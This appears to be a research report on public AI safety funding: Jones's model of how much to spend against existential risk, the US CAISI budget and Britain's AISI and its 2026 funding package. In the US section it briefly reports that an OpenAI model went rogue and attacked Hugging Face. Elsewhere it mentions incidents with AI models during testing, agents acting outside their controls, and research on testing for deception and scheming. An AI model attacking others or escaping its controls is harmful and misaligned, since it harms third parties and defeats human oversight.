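Even with a reliable figure for the safety share, a government wouldn't know whether it was spending enough. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to work out the right amount from the benefits of reducing existential risk, meaning the risk that AI kills everyone.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. People might reasonably pay a lot to avoid such a risk, if the spending would reduce it.

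In the model, people spend a share x of their income on reducing the risk and consume the rest. After some years the catastrophe either happens or doesn't, with probability

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%. φ is the fraction of that risk that money can remove, which Jones sets at a half. α measures how well spending works. Jones chooses it by assuming that spending a whole year's GDP on the problem would eliminate half of the removable risk. With ten years to prepare, α is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9.

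The best x is the one at which another dollar of spending is worth exactly a dollar of lost consumption. With Jones's assumption about how people value consumption, that happens when

e^(αx) = αφδ₀v(1 − x)²,

where v is the value of the life people will have left after the ten years. It comes to about 120 times a year's consumption. When x is 0, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 4.2, so the first dollar brings more than $4 of benefit. As spending grows, the left side rises because the cheapest reductions in risk have gone. The right side falls because people miss the consumption they give up. The two sides meet when x is 15.8% of GDP.

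That is about $13,400 a year for each American. After ten years of it, the risk has fallen from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending (share of GDP per year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% at the start | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% at the start | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
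| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, with a starting risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

But a government can't tell which run matches its situation, so averaging the best share from each run doesn't give it the best share to choose. With Jones's ranges and a fixed period of ten years, the single share that does best on average is about 12%. A one-in-three chance of wasting the money therefore doesn't justify spending nothing.

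### Objections to the model

The large percentages depend on mitigation being expensive. Nobody has measured α, and Jones presents it as an assumption. If spending 1% of GDP for one year, rather than 100%, were enough to halve the removable risk, the best level of spending under the same equation would be about 0.9% of GDP. The case for spending something would be stronger, but the amount would be far smaller.

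It is also unclear what the money would achieve. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* makes this point about Jones's comparison with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the pandemic, mostly by staying at home and doing less business, and it was fairly clear how that would save lives. Both the danger and the remedy are more speculative with AI.

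Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones separates risk reduction from AI development by assuming that AI arrives anyway. If the main remedy is to build AI more slowly, the cost is mostly lost income and barely appears in a research budget. One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion, nearly a hundred times the federal AI research total that SCSP found, so research grants could be only a small part of that sum.

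For the risk itself, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but deliberately uses a lower figure. Lashkari lists reasons to distrust such surveys, including the framing of the questions, and quotes a former president of the main American AI society, who thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

Disagreement about the starting risk matters a great deal, but only when the estimates are very far apart. With Jones's other inputs, the best spending is still 8.3% of GDP if the 5% estimate is ten times too high. It drops to zero once the risk is below about 0.24%, which would be the case if the estimate were fifty times too high.

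The baseline also assumes that everyone pays. If ten equal countries shared the benefit and only one paid, that country's first dollar would bring its own people about 42 cents of benefit instead of $4.20. A government that considered only its own citizens could then reasonably spend nothing, although all ten countries would gain from an agreement to spend together.

The model doesn't rely on any concern for people who aren't born yet. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes in general. This matters politically because voters may not accept large sacrifices for the distant future.

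### A minimum share of the budget

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. They based that figure on a judgment about priorities rather than on a model like Jones's.

If safety gets a third of the total, it gets £1 for every £2 spent on capabilities. To reach a third, a government that spends £5 on safety for every £95 on capabilities would have to raise the £5 to £47.50, almost ten times as much, if it kept capabilities spending the same. If the total were fixed, it would have to cut capabilities spending by about 30%.

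The target is easy to state and should be easy to check, which is useful when ministers make vague promises. But whether a government meets it depends heavily on how safety is defined. Suppose the same government also spends 5 on standards and oversight and 40 on defence against AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks. Its safety share is 5% on the narrow definition, 10% on the middle one and 34% on the broad one. It could therefore claim to have met the target by using a broader definition, without funding any more alignment researchers.

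A share can also be high when spending is tiny. A country with almost no AI research could reach a safety share of a third with a couple of grants, while a country with a huge research programme might do far more for safety at 10%. The value of spending another pound on safety research depends on how much is already spent and who is available to do the work.

### How much the field can absorb

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of about 620 full-time technical safety researchers. A third of the roughly $3 billion federal total would be $1 billion a year, or $1.6 million per researcher. One percent of American GDP would be about $470 million each.

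The workforce is larger than 620, because many people who write safety papers work outside the dedicated organisations. Computing can also absorb a lot of money without new staff. Still, a sudden tenfold increase in funding would probably go partly into higher pay, as Goolsbee found for American research spending, and partly into weak projects.

Training researchers takes time, so a government that wants to spend billions well in five years would have to pay for doctoral places and fellowships now. If the field could grow by 50% a year without losing quality (an invented rate), 620 researchers would become about 4,700 after five years. At $500,000 each for pay, support and computing, their annual cost would rise from $310 million to about $2.4 billion.

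The expert survey by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that the next grants could bring more modest gains. Its 53 respondents rated the areas they knew, out of a list of 105, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of those who gave their background, about half were academics, most of the others worked in industry or for non-profits, and one worked for a government.

An important area was one where success would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying average importance by average tractability, the prospect of measurable progress with an extra $10 million:

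| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

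The ranking of safety areas is unreliable because only three people rated the importance of the top one. If one of them had given it a 2 instead of a 5, it would have fallen to the bottom of the top fifteen. One respondent also worried that research in this area could help developers build stronger systems, which would make it partly capabilities research.

Thirteen of the fifteen areas that O'Brien and colleagues listed as most promising averaged at least 4 on both scales. Giving each of the thirteen $10 million would cost $130 million over two years, or $65 million a year. This is a cautious minimum for what the field could use well, because the survey covered only the first $10 million in each area and left out governance. It may still be slightly too high, because people who work in an area have a reason to say that more money would help, and the thirteen areas might compete for the same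 researchers.

Some important areas need far more. Respondents rated access control (limiting who can reach a model and what they can make it do) 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments start larger security programmes for such problems, lasting two to five years. These programmes could also draw on security engineers with no AI experience, who far outnumber alignment researchers.

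## Safety spending in the United States federal budget

Congress gave CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, up to $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. CAISI received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

CAISI is part of NIST. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes a statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, in which Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. The statement allotted up to $10 million of that to CAISI but set no minimum.

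Civilian agencies spent about $3.3 billion on AI research in fiscal 2025. CAISI's $10 million is about 0.3% of that, and NIST's $55 million is about 1.7%.

Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of safety's share. Both divide 2026 money by a 2025 total, and CAISI and NIST spend some of that money on work other than safety. The percentages also leave out safety research at other agencies, which could easily cost more than CAISI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, is seeking $655.2 million for AI in fiscal 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing. If 2% of that went to safety research, NSF would spend about $13 million on it.

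### CAISI's other job

CAISI also promotes American AI. NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for it:

- helping AI spread through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition between the US and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

The first two are trade promotion. The last two are mostly security, which counts as safety work. Tracking China is harder to classify, because a test of a Chinese model like GLM-5.2 can reveal both how dangerous the model is and how far China has caught up.

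If each area takes a fifth of the budget (an invented split), CAISI spends $4 million on safety work, or $6 million if tracking China counts as safety work. Its share of civilian AI research then drops from 0.3% to between 0.1% and 0.2%.

The promotional role may also be why CAISI has kept its political support. The administration's stated reasons for giving it more money are mainly about competition.

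### The request for 2027

Each spring the president sends Congress a budget request, which Congress does not have to follow. The request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. It would also cut NIST as a whole by 53.8% and the NSF by 54.7%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion.

The $27 million consists of the existing $10 million, about $0.9 million in adjustments to NIST's AI budget and a $16.1 million increase. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) instead shows CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million. Gates and Szakal probably counted the adjustments twice, once in the starting figure and once in the increase.

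About $11 million of the increase is for testing American and foreign systems for their abilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million is for research on the most advanced ("frontier") models and for publishing evaluations of them. The official purpose of that $5 million, as quoted by the House Science Committee, includes promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The increase would also pay for 34 posts in addition to the 93 that NIST already has for AI.

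The 53.8% cut to NIST sounds worse than it is. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* breaks it down roughly as follows:

| What would go | Reduction ($ million) |
|---|---|
| One-off projects that members of Congress added in 2026 | 663 |
| Federal support for a network of centres that advise small manufacturers | 175 |
| Laboratory programmes | 115 |
| Construction and maintenance | 40 |

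One-off projects account for two thirds of the reduction. Excluding them, NIST's budget would still fall by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million.

AI is the only programme that would grow under NIST's request. Quantum science would lose about $30 million, biotechnology $20 million, and fundamental and applied metrology (the science of measurement) $53 million. Together, the non-AI laboratory programmes would lose $145 million, nine times what CAISI would gain, so the administration evidently wanted most of those cuts for reasons other than making room for AI testing.

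### Direction and level

The administration asked to nearly triple CAISI's budget while cutting most of the programmes around it. This counts against the claim that public funders underfund safety work because its successes are hard to see, at least for evaluation. If the claim were true, CAISI should be among the first to lose money when an administration cuts science. However, this is one request in one year, and Congress may not agree to it.

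CAISI's small budget is only weak evidence for the claim. It stayed at $10 million for three years while AI systems improved enormously, and even $27 million would be 0.8% of the $3.3 billion. We would expect a small budget if the claim were true, but also if CAISI were just a new office in a small agency, or if legislators hadn't yet decided what they wanted it to do.

The increase is not evidence of crowding in either, because an administration that is keen on AI and worried about China may want to spend more on both AI research and AI testing.

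### The campaign for a bigger budget

In April 2026, a coalition organised by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the House committee that writes spending bills to raise NIST's AI funding, but didn't name a sum. The signatories included AI safety organisations, universities and the software company Workday.

The coalition argued partly from demonstrated capacity, citing NIST's century of work on technical standards and the widespread use of its AI Risk Management Framework. Because CAISI is part of NIST, the coalition could use NIST's track record to support CAISI's safety work.

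Two months later, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. The sum is less than the $27 million the administration had already requested.

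Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

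| | CAISI's annual budget | As a share of $3.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | 0.3% |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | 0.6% |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 0.8% |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 3.0% |

At the hearing on 22 July, Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, whether CAISI had enough money. Kratsios said it could "certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that the experts it needs could easily earn more at private companies, so it has to be able to recruit talented people for temporary stints in government. This is the pay problem discussed earlier, which companies' spending probably causes.

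That same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte told the hearing that the attack showed how urgent CAISI's mission was, FedScoop reported. The attack may help the campaign, but it can't have started it, because the administration had asked for its increase in April and Obernolte had proposed $100 million in June.

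The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have CAISI test AI systems for security flaws and for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. CAISI would have no power to regulate, and companies would take part in tests voluntarily. It could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15, but withdrew it too.

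Parts of the bill would make CAISI's successes harder to see. CAISI could decide whether to publish an evaluation, but it couldn't publish a company's information without the company's consent. If it found a dangerous flaw and the company quietly fixed it before release, few outsiders would know. But the bill would also require an annual report to Congress on CAISI's budget, goals and measures of success. The report could give legislators some basis for judging CAISI, and would make the safety share easier to calculate.

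### What Congress has done so far

Both chambers have rejected most of the proposed cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill for the NSF and NIST on 12 November. The table compares the proposals, in billions of dollars:

| | 2026 law | President's request | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| NIST | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.30 | 1.1 |

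The House figure for NIST includes $275 million for projects chosen by members of Congress. Gates and Szakal put the House total without those projects at $1.03 billion. The House would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, slightly less than the $729 million the president requested. To give CAISI the full increase, the House would therefore have to cut the other laboratory programmes by a little more than the president proposed.

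Neither the House figures nor the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the Senate bill, shows how much CAISI would get. A larger NIST budget doesn't guarantee more money for CAISI.

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full-year budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* is a stopgap that expires on 11 December. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, negotiations over funding levels were still under way in mid-November. A stopgap normally keeps spending near the previous year's rate, so each extension would delay any increase for CAISI.

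Even after a spending bill becomes law, agencies may not spend the money as Congress intended. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, notes growing concern in Congress that agencies delay, redirect or fail to spend it.

Capabilities research also seems unlikely to be CAISI's main rival for funding, given how Congress divides the money. The Senate bill provides $81.1 billion for agencies including NASA ($24.9 billion) and the FBI ($11.5 billion). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the need to balance law enforcement, national security, economic development, research and space exploration with limited resources. Giving CAISI $100 million would take about 0.12% of the bill, and legislators could find that money in dozens of places without cutting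 AI research.

They did find money for other things at NIST. The one-off projects in its 2026 budget cost 66 times as much as CAISI.

### Grants for university researchers

The NSF's budget probably matters more to safety researchers in universities than CAISI's does, because the NSF is a major funder of academic computer science and CAISI mostly does its own testing.

Under the president's request, the NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals, down from 18%. The earlier model of noisy selection suggests that safety proposals would suffer disproportionately. With the same invented numbers, the effect would be:

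| | When 18% succeed | When 7% succeed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities proposals funded | 24.4% | 11.9% | 51% |
| Safety proposals funded | 11.5% | 2.1% | 82% |
| Safety's share of awards | 32% | 15% | |

The model assumes that NSF reviewers find safety proposals harder to judge, but nobody has shown this. Even an equal fall for both kinds of proposal would be a heavy loss, though. A $17 million increase for CAISI wouldn't necessarily make up for it, because university researchers might get none of that money.

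Grants were scarce even before the proposed cuts. In 2021, Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the NSF's director, told Congress that the agency was funding only half of what it could have funded, because of its budget. If rejected proposals included good safety research, a larger NSF budget could have helped safety without any change in how reviewers treat track records.

The NSF has also set money aside for safety. In 2023 it opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme run with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The call for proposals covered two rounds of about $10 million each, as much as CAISI gets in a year. Like Britain's Alignment Project, the programme was open only to safety proposals. If its effects faded as quickly as those of the medical grants that Myers studied, two rounds would be unlikely to establish a field.

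DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also funded some safety work. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme looked for ways to defend AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. This robustness research counts as safety under the middle definition but not the narrow one. The $3.3 billion total also excludes defence programmes like this one, since it covers only civilian agencies.

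More programmes may follow. When the House Science Committee approved the CAISI bill, it also approved bills that would have NIST set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems and would have the NSF support training for people who build trustworthy AI. Roll Call reports that the committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power, into law. None of these bills would guarantee money for safety research.

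### The Genesis Mission

The budgets above are far smaller than that of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The $5 billion effort has 278 projects and aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy is connecting its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data into a single platform.

The $5 billion the U.S. government pledged for AI in scientific research is 500 times CAISI's 2026 budget. Spread evenly over five years, it would still be 100 times that budget each year. In *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, Kovac (2026) reported both the pledge and Kratsios's admission that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

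Not all of this is capabilities research. A physicist who uses an existing model to analyse a fusion experiment does not make the model more capable. The department's 26 published scientific challenges cover energy, discovery science and national security.

Some of the mission probably makes AI systems more capable. One part, a consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory, works on new AI models for science. Other parts are harder to classify. Congress separately gave the department $150 million to clean and organise scientific data for AI, which could help train stronger models or only make it easier for chemists to find past results. If a tenth of the $5 billion went to capabilities research, that would be $500 million, or 50 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

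The gap in spending is large on almost any definition, but it doesn't show that the Genesis Mission has taken money from safety. Congress funds the Department of Energy and NIST in different bills, so cutting the mission wouldn't automatically free any money for CAISI.

The mission could still make CAISI's job harder by hiring people with similar skills. It could also help if safety researchers get time on the platform.

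### Oversight that companies pay for

Some oversight of AI doesn't appear in the federal budget because companies pay for it. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later.

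If each of the six companies spent $10 million a year on audits (an invented figure), together they would spend $60 million, six times CAISI's 2026 budget. Spending on oversight would rise by that amount while the government's safety share stayed the same. A low public share therefore matters less if companies do pay for good audits.

But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Someone independent still has to set the standards and check the auditors' work, and that takes public money and expertise. The audits could make it harder for CAISI to do that work, because auditors will want to hire the same few people who know how to test advanced models.

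The commitments are also voluntary, so a company could abandon them when money gets tight.

### Why CAISI's budget is small but may grow

CAISI's institutional history probably best explains the size of its budget. CAISI began as a small office in an agency that sets measurement standards. It then received $10 million three years in a row, through changes of president and name. Legislators usually start from the previous year's figure, so a new office can stay small for a long time without anyone deciding that its work is unimportant.

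Politics explains the proposed increase for CAISI better than demonstrated capacity does. In its request, the administration presents CAISI as a way to speed up innovation and help American AI dominate foreign markets. The same request would cut funding for the NSF by more than half and for NIST's fundamental and applied metrology by about a fifth, although both have far longer records than CAISI. An administration that mainly rewarded demonstrated capacity would be very unlikely to choose those cuts.

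Demonstrated capacity has had some influence. The Department of Energy was an obvious choice to run the Genesis Mission because it already had the supercomputers and laboratories. But this capacity mattered only once the president wanted a programme of AI for science.

CAISI's small budget may also be part of the reason it hasn't been offered $100 million. Its budget is about $10 million, and an office that has never managed a large budget can't show that it would manage one well. This is the most plausible way for the compounding link to operate in the American budget. However, Obernolte and Lofgren were willing to support the larger sum, and the reason Obernolte gave for withdrawing the amendment was uncertainty about the cost of CAISI's work, not doubt about its competence.

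The final 2027 budget will help to distinguish between these explanations. If Congress restores most of the money for the NSF and NIST but leaves CAISI at $10 million, habit will have influenced the budget more than the administration's enthusiasm did. If CAISI gets its $27 million, there will be much less reason to think that American politicians neglect AI evaluation because they can't see its results.

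## Safety spending in Britain and other national AI budgets

Britain looks like the strongest counterexample to the claim that rewarding demonstrated capacity crowds out AI safety research. It gives universities much of their research money by a formula based on past results, so it is one of the places where crowding out should be visible. Yet AISI was due to receive £60 million in the current financial year even before the government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. At October's exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's 2026 budget.

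### AISI's budget since 2023

In April 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI, which became AISI that November. The £100 million wasn't an annual budget, so it can't be compared directly with later figures.

Yearly figures come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published its research plans up to 2029/30, including these (in millions of pounds):

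| | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2029/30 | Change from 2025/26 to 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | −9% |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 145 | +12% |
| UKRI | 8,811 | 9,220 | 9,986 | +13% |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency | 184 | 220 | 400 | +117% |

AISI was the only one of the four whose funding was due to fall. According to a footnote, its funding was meant "to maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, £60 million would buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. So the government was planning for a slightly smaller AISI while the systems it tests were improving quickly.

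The invisibility of AISI's successes does not seem to explain this. The National Measurement System, which looks after the standards behind accurate weights, clocks and instruments, is hardly more visible to voters, yet its budget was due to grow almost as fast as UKRI's.

If AISI's budget had grown from £66 million at the same rate as UKRI's, it would have received about £289 million over the four years from 2026/27. The plan gave it £240 million, about £49 million less. This gap is the closest thing to evidence of crowding out in the British figures, but it is weak evidence because nobody knows whether AISI's budget would have kept pace with UKRI's if the government had spent less on other things.

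DSIT also wants the freedom to adjust its spending from year to year, cutting investments that are "not delivering the outcomes expected" and putting more into those that drive growth or deliver impact. This applies capability-following funding to whole programmes. It could hurt a testing institute if officials judged the institute by economic growth, or help if they gave it credit for finding dangerous flaws.

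### Grants for researchers outside government

AISI's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, the government put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The 60 projects in the first round could therefore receive at most £450,000 each on average. Some of the public money probably comes from AISI's own budget, so adding the £27 million to the £240 million would count it twice.

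The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs risky research, has a separate £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers want to make it possible to use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. Suppose a company wants AI to help balance a power grid. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and specify which outcomes are acceptable, such as a chance of blackout below some limit. The AI would then propose a way of running the grid, with a proof that it stays within the limit. A simpler program would check the proof, and the company would use the proposal only if the proof passed.

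The operator still has to trust the model of the grid, which may leave out something important. If the method works, companies will use AI where they wouldn't have dared to before, so the programme may also speed up AI adoption. The programme still counts as safety research under the narrow definition. If ARIA spends the £59 million evenly over four years, the programme costs about £15 million a year, or 7% of ARIA's budget for 2026/27.

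### The October 2026 package

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced a set of AI measures on 24 October, four days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the security measures, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) collects the sums for the whole list:

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
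| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
| AISI | 120 |
| Centre for finding software vulnerabilities | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 |
| **Security programmes** | **415** |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | 60 |
| Research and procurement from British AI companies | 60 |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
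| AI challenge prize | 15 |
| **Total** | **621** |

AISI gets 19% of the £621 million total, and the four security programmes together get 67%. The government didn't publish that total itself. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes the entire package as security money, including the chip academy.

On Budget day the government added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI agents acting outside their intended controls and respond to incidents, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the whole package at more than £700 million. The items above total £685 million, and a further £10 million a year to study AI's effects on jobs may make up the difference.

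Applying the three definitions of safety work to the two lists gives:

| Definition | What counts as safety | Share of £621 million | Share of £685 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | AISI | 19% | 18% |
| Middle | AISI and the agentic security unit | 19% | 23% |
| Broad | Those two, plus cyber and biological defence | 67% | 70% |

The jump comes almost entirely from biology and cyber security. Some of that money is only loosely connected to the dangers of AI. The biosecurity initiative includes £65 million for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures, which would be just as useful against a natural epidemic. The National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber companies, which is at least partly industrial policy. Leaving out these two amounts lowers the broad share of the £685 million from 70% to 57%.

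The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in kind from OpenAI and Anthropic, which EconoTimes describes as resources and services such as credits for using the companies' models. Counting it would raise the broad share to 77%, but credits presumably cost the companies less to provide than their face value. The arrangement is also a little awkward, because AISI tests these companies' models while another part of the government's programme depends on their contributions.

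### How many years the money covers

HM Treasury doesn't state a period for AISI's £120 million. Of the items in the table, only the AI Economics Institute's £23 million has a known one, three years, according to Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*. The period makes a big difference to how much AISI can do:

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's annual budget | Increase on £60 million |
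|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million | 100% |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | 67% |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | 50% |

Even the smallest of these is a large increase. The earlier plan fell short of UKRI's growth by £49 million, and the £120 million is also more than twice that amount.

AISI's 19% share is less certain. If its money lasts four years and everything else on the £621 million list lasts two, AISI gets 11% of the yearly spending. If the periods are reversed, it gets 32%.

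### Why AISI got more

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. Software flaws had also forced government websites across Europe offline the week before the Budget. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said at the time that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in some public-sector systems, according to Stan.

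Part of the claim's reasoning holds up well in Britain. The money came after people had seen things go wrong, much as American voters rewarded disaster relief more than preparedness. But the British government responded by paying for prevention, which does not follow from a simple version of the claim.

AISI's record may have helped too. An institute that already tests AI models is an obvious choice for a minister who wants more testing quickly. Twelve days before the announcement, Narayan (2026) praised AISI in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, for bringing together more than a hundred technical experts. If that capacity persuaded the Treasury, rewarding demonstrated capacity benefited safety.

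The incidents are a more likely reason for DSIT's change of plan than AISI's record, because AISI already had two years of work behind it in October 2025, when DSIT planned to hold its budget flat. The record probably helped decide who got the money.

The government also gave £70 million to a vulnerability centre and £40 million to an agentic security unit that didn't exist yet. Neither had a track record of its own, though ministers may have relied on the records of the people they expected to run them.

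Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state had no way to enforce them. Parliament had to pay for the capacity before anyone could demonstrate it. Oversight bodies often begin this way, so a funder who required a track record first would never start one.

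### Counting the larger commitments once

The October package is small compared with what Britain had already promised for AI. The 2025 spending review set aside £2 billion for the government's AI plan from 2026–27 to 2029–30, Highways Magazine reported. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* counts AISI's £240 million, or 12%, as part of that sum. The £2 billion also includes up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI unit to support British companies.

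Several later announcements repeat money from earlier ones. The clearest case is a supercomputer in Edinburgh, for which the spending review promised up to £750 million. A year later, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* presented a £1.1 billion hardware plan that includes £750 million for a "new national AI supercomputer". This is probably the same machine, because Blackman (2026), in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, also places it in Edinburgh.

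It is also unclear whether the £2 billion includes the supercomputer. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists it as a separate commitment, but *Autumn Budget 2025*, by BCS, the British professional body for computing, includes it in a £2 billion total for AI infrastructure. That total also includes £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing. With AISI's £240 million and Sovereign AI's £500 million, the supercomputer and the AI Research Resource would bring the total to £2.49 billion, too much for a £2 billion budget unless some programmes spend well below their limits. The supercomputer therefore seems more likely to be a separate commitment.

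The £500 million fund also appears more than once. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* describes Sovereign AI as a new £500 million venture fund, but this looks like the same unit as in the spending review. The competition announced in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) may draw on the same fund.

Removing the likely repeats leaves much less money than the headlines suggest:

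| Commitment | Announced (£ million) | Probably not counted elsewhere (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI plan in the 2025 spending review | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | 750 | 0 to 750 |
| Sovereign AI | 500 | 0 |
| Hardware plan | 1,100 | 350 |
| Competition for public services | 100 | 0 to 100 |
| October 2026 items, including Budget day | 685 | 685 |
| **Total** | **5,135** | **3,035 to 3,885** |

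AISI's £240 million and £120 million add up to £360 million, which is 7% of the headline total and between 9% and 12% of the total with repeated items counted once. If the supercomputer in the hardware plan is a second machine rather than a repeat, the share could be as low as 8%. Adding ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to both the safety spending and the total would raise the share by one or two percentage points.

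These figures combine different kinds of spending. Supercomputers are expensive and can also serve safety projects. Without the Edinburgh supercomputer and the £1 billion for the AI Research Resource in the larger total, AISI's share rises from 9% to 17%. The government may also recover some of the money Sovereign AI spends on stakes in companies, but not what AISI spends on staff and tests.

Comparing AISI with UKRI is cleaner because DSIT gives them separate budget lines for the same four years. UKRI will spend £1.6 billion directly on AI between 2026 and 2030, according to a government statement reproduced by UKPOL, an archive of political speeches and announcements. AISI's original £240 million is 13% of the two budgets combined. Adding all of the extra £120 million would raise its share to 18%.

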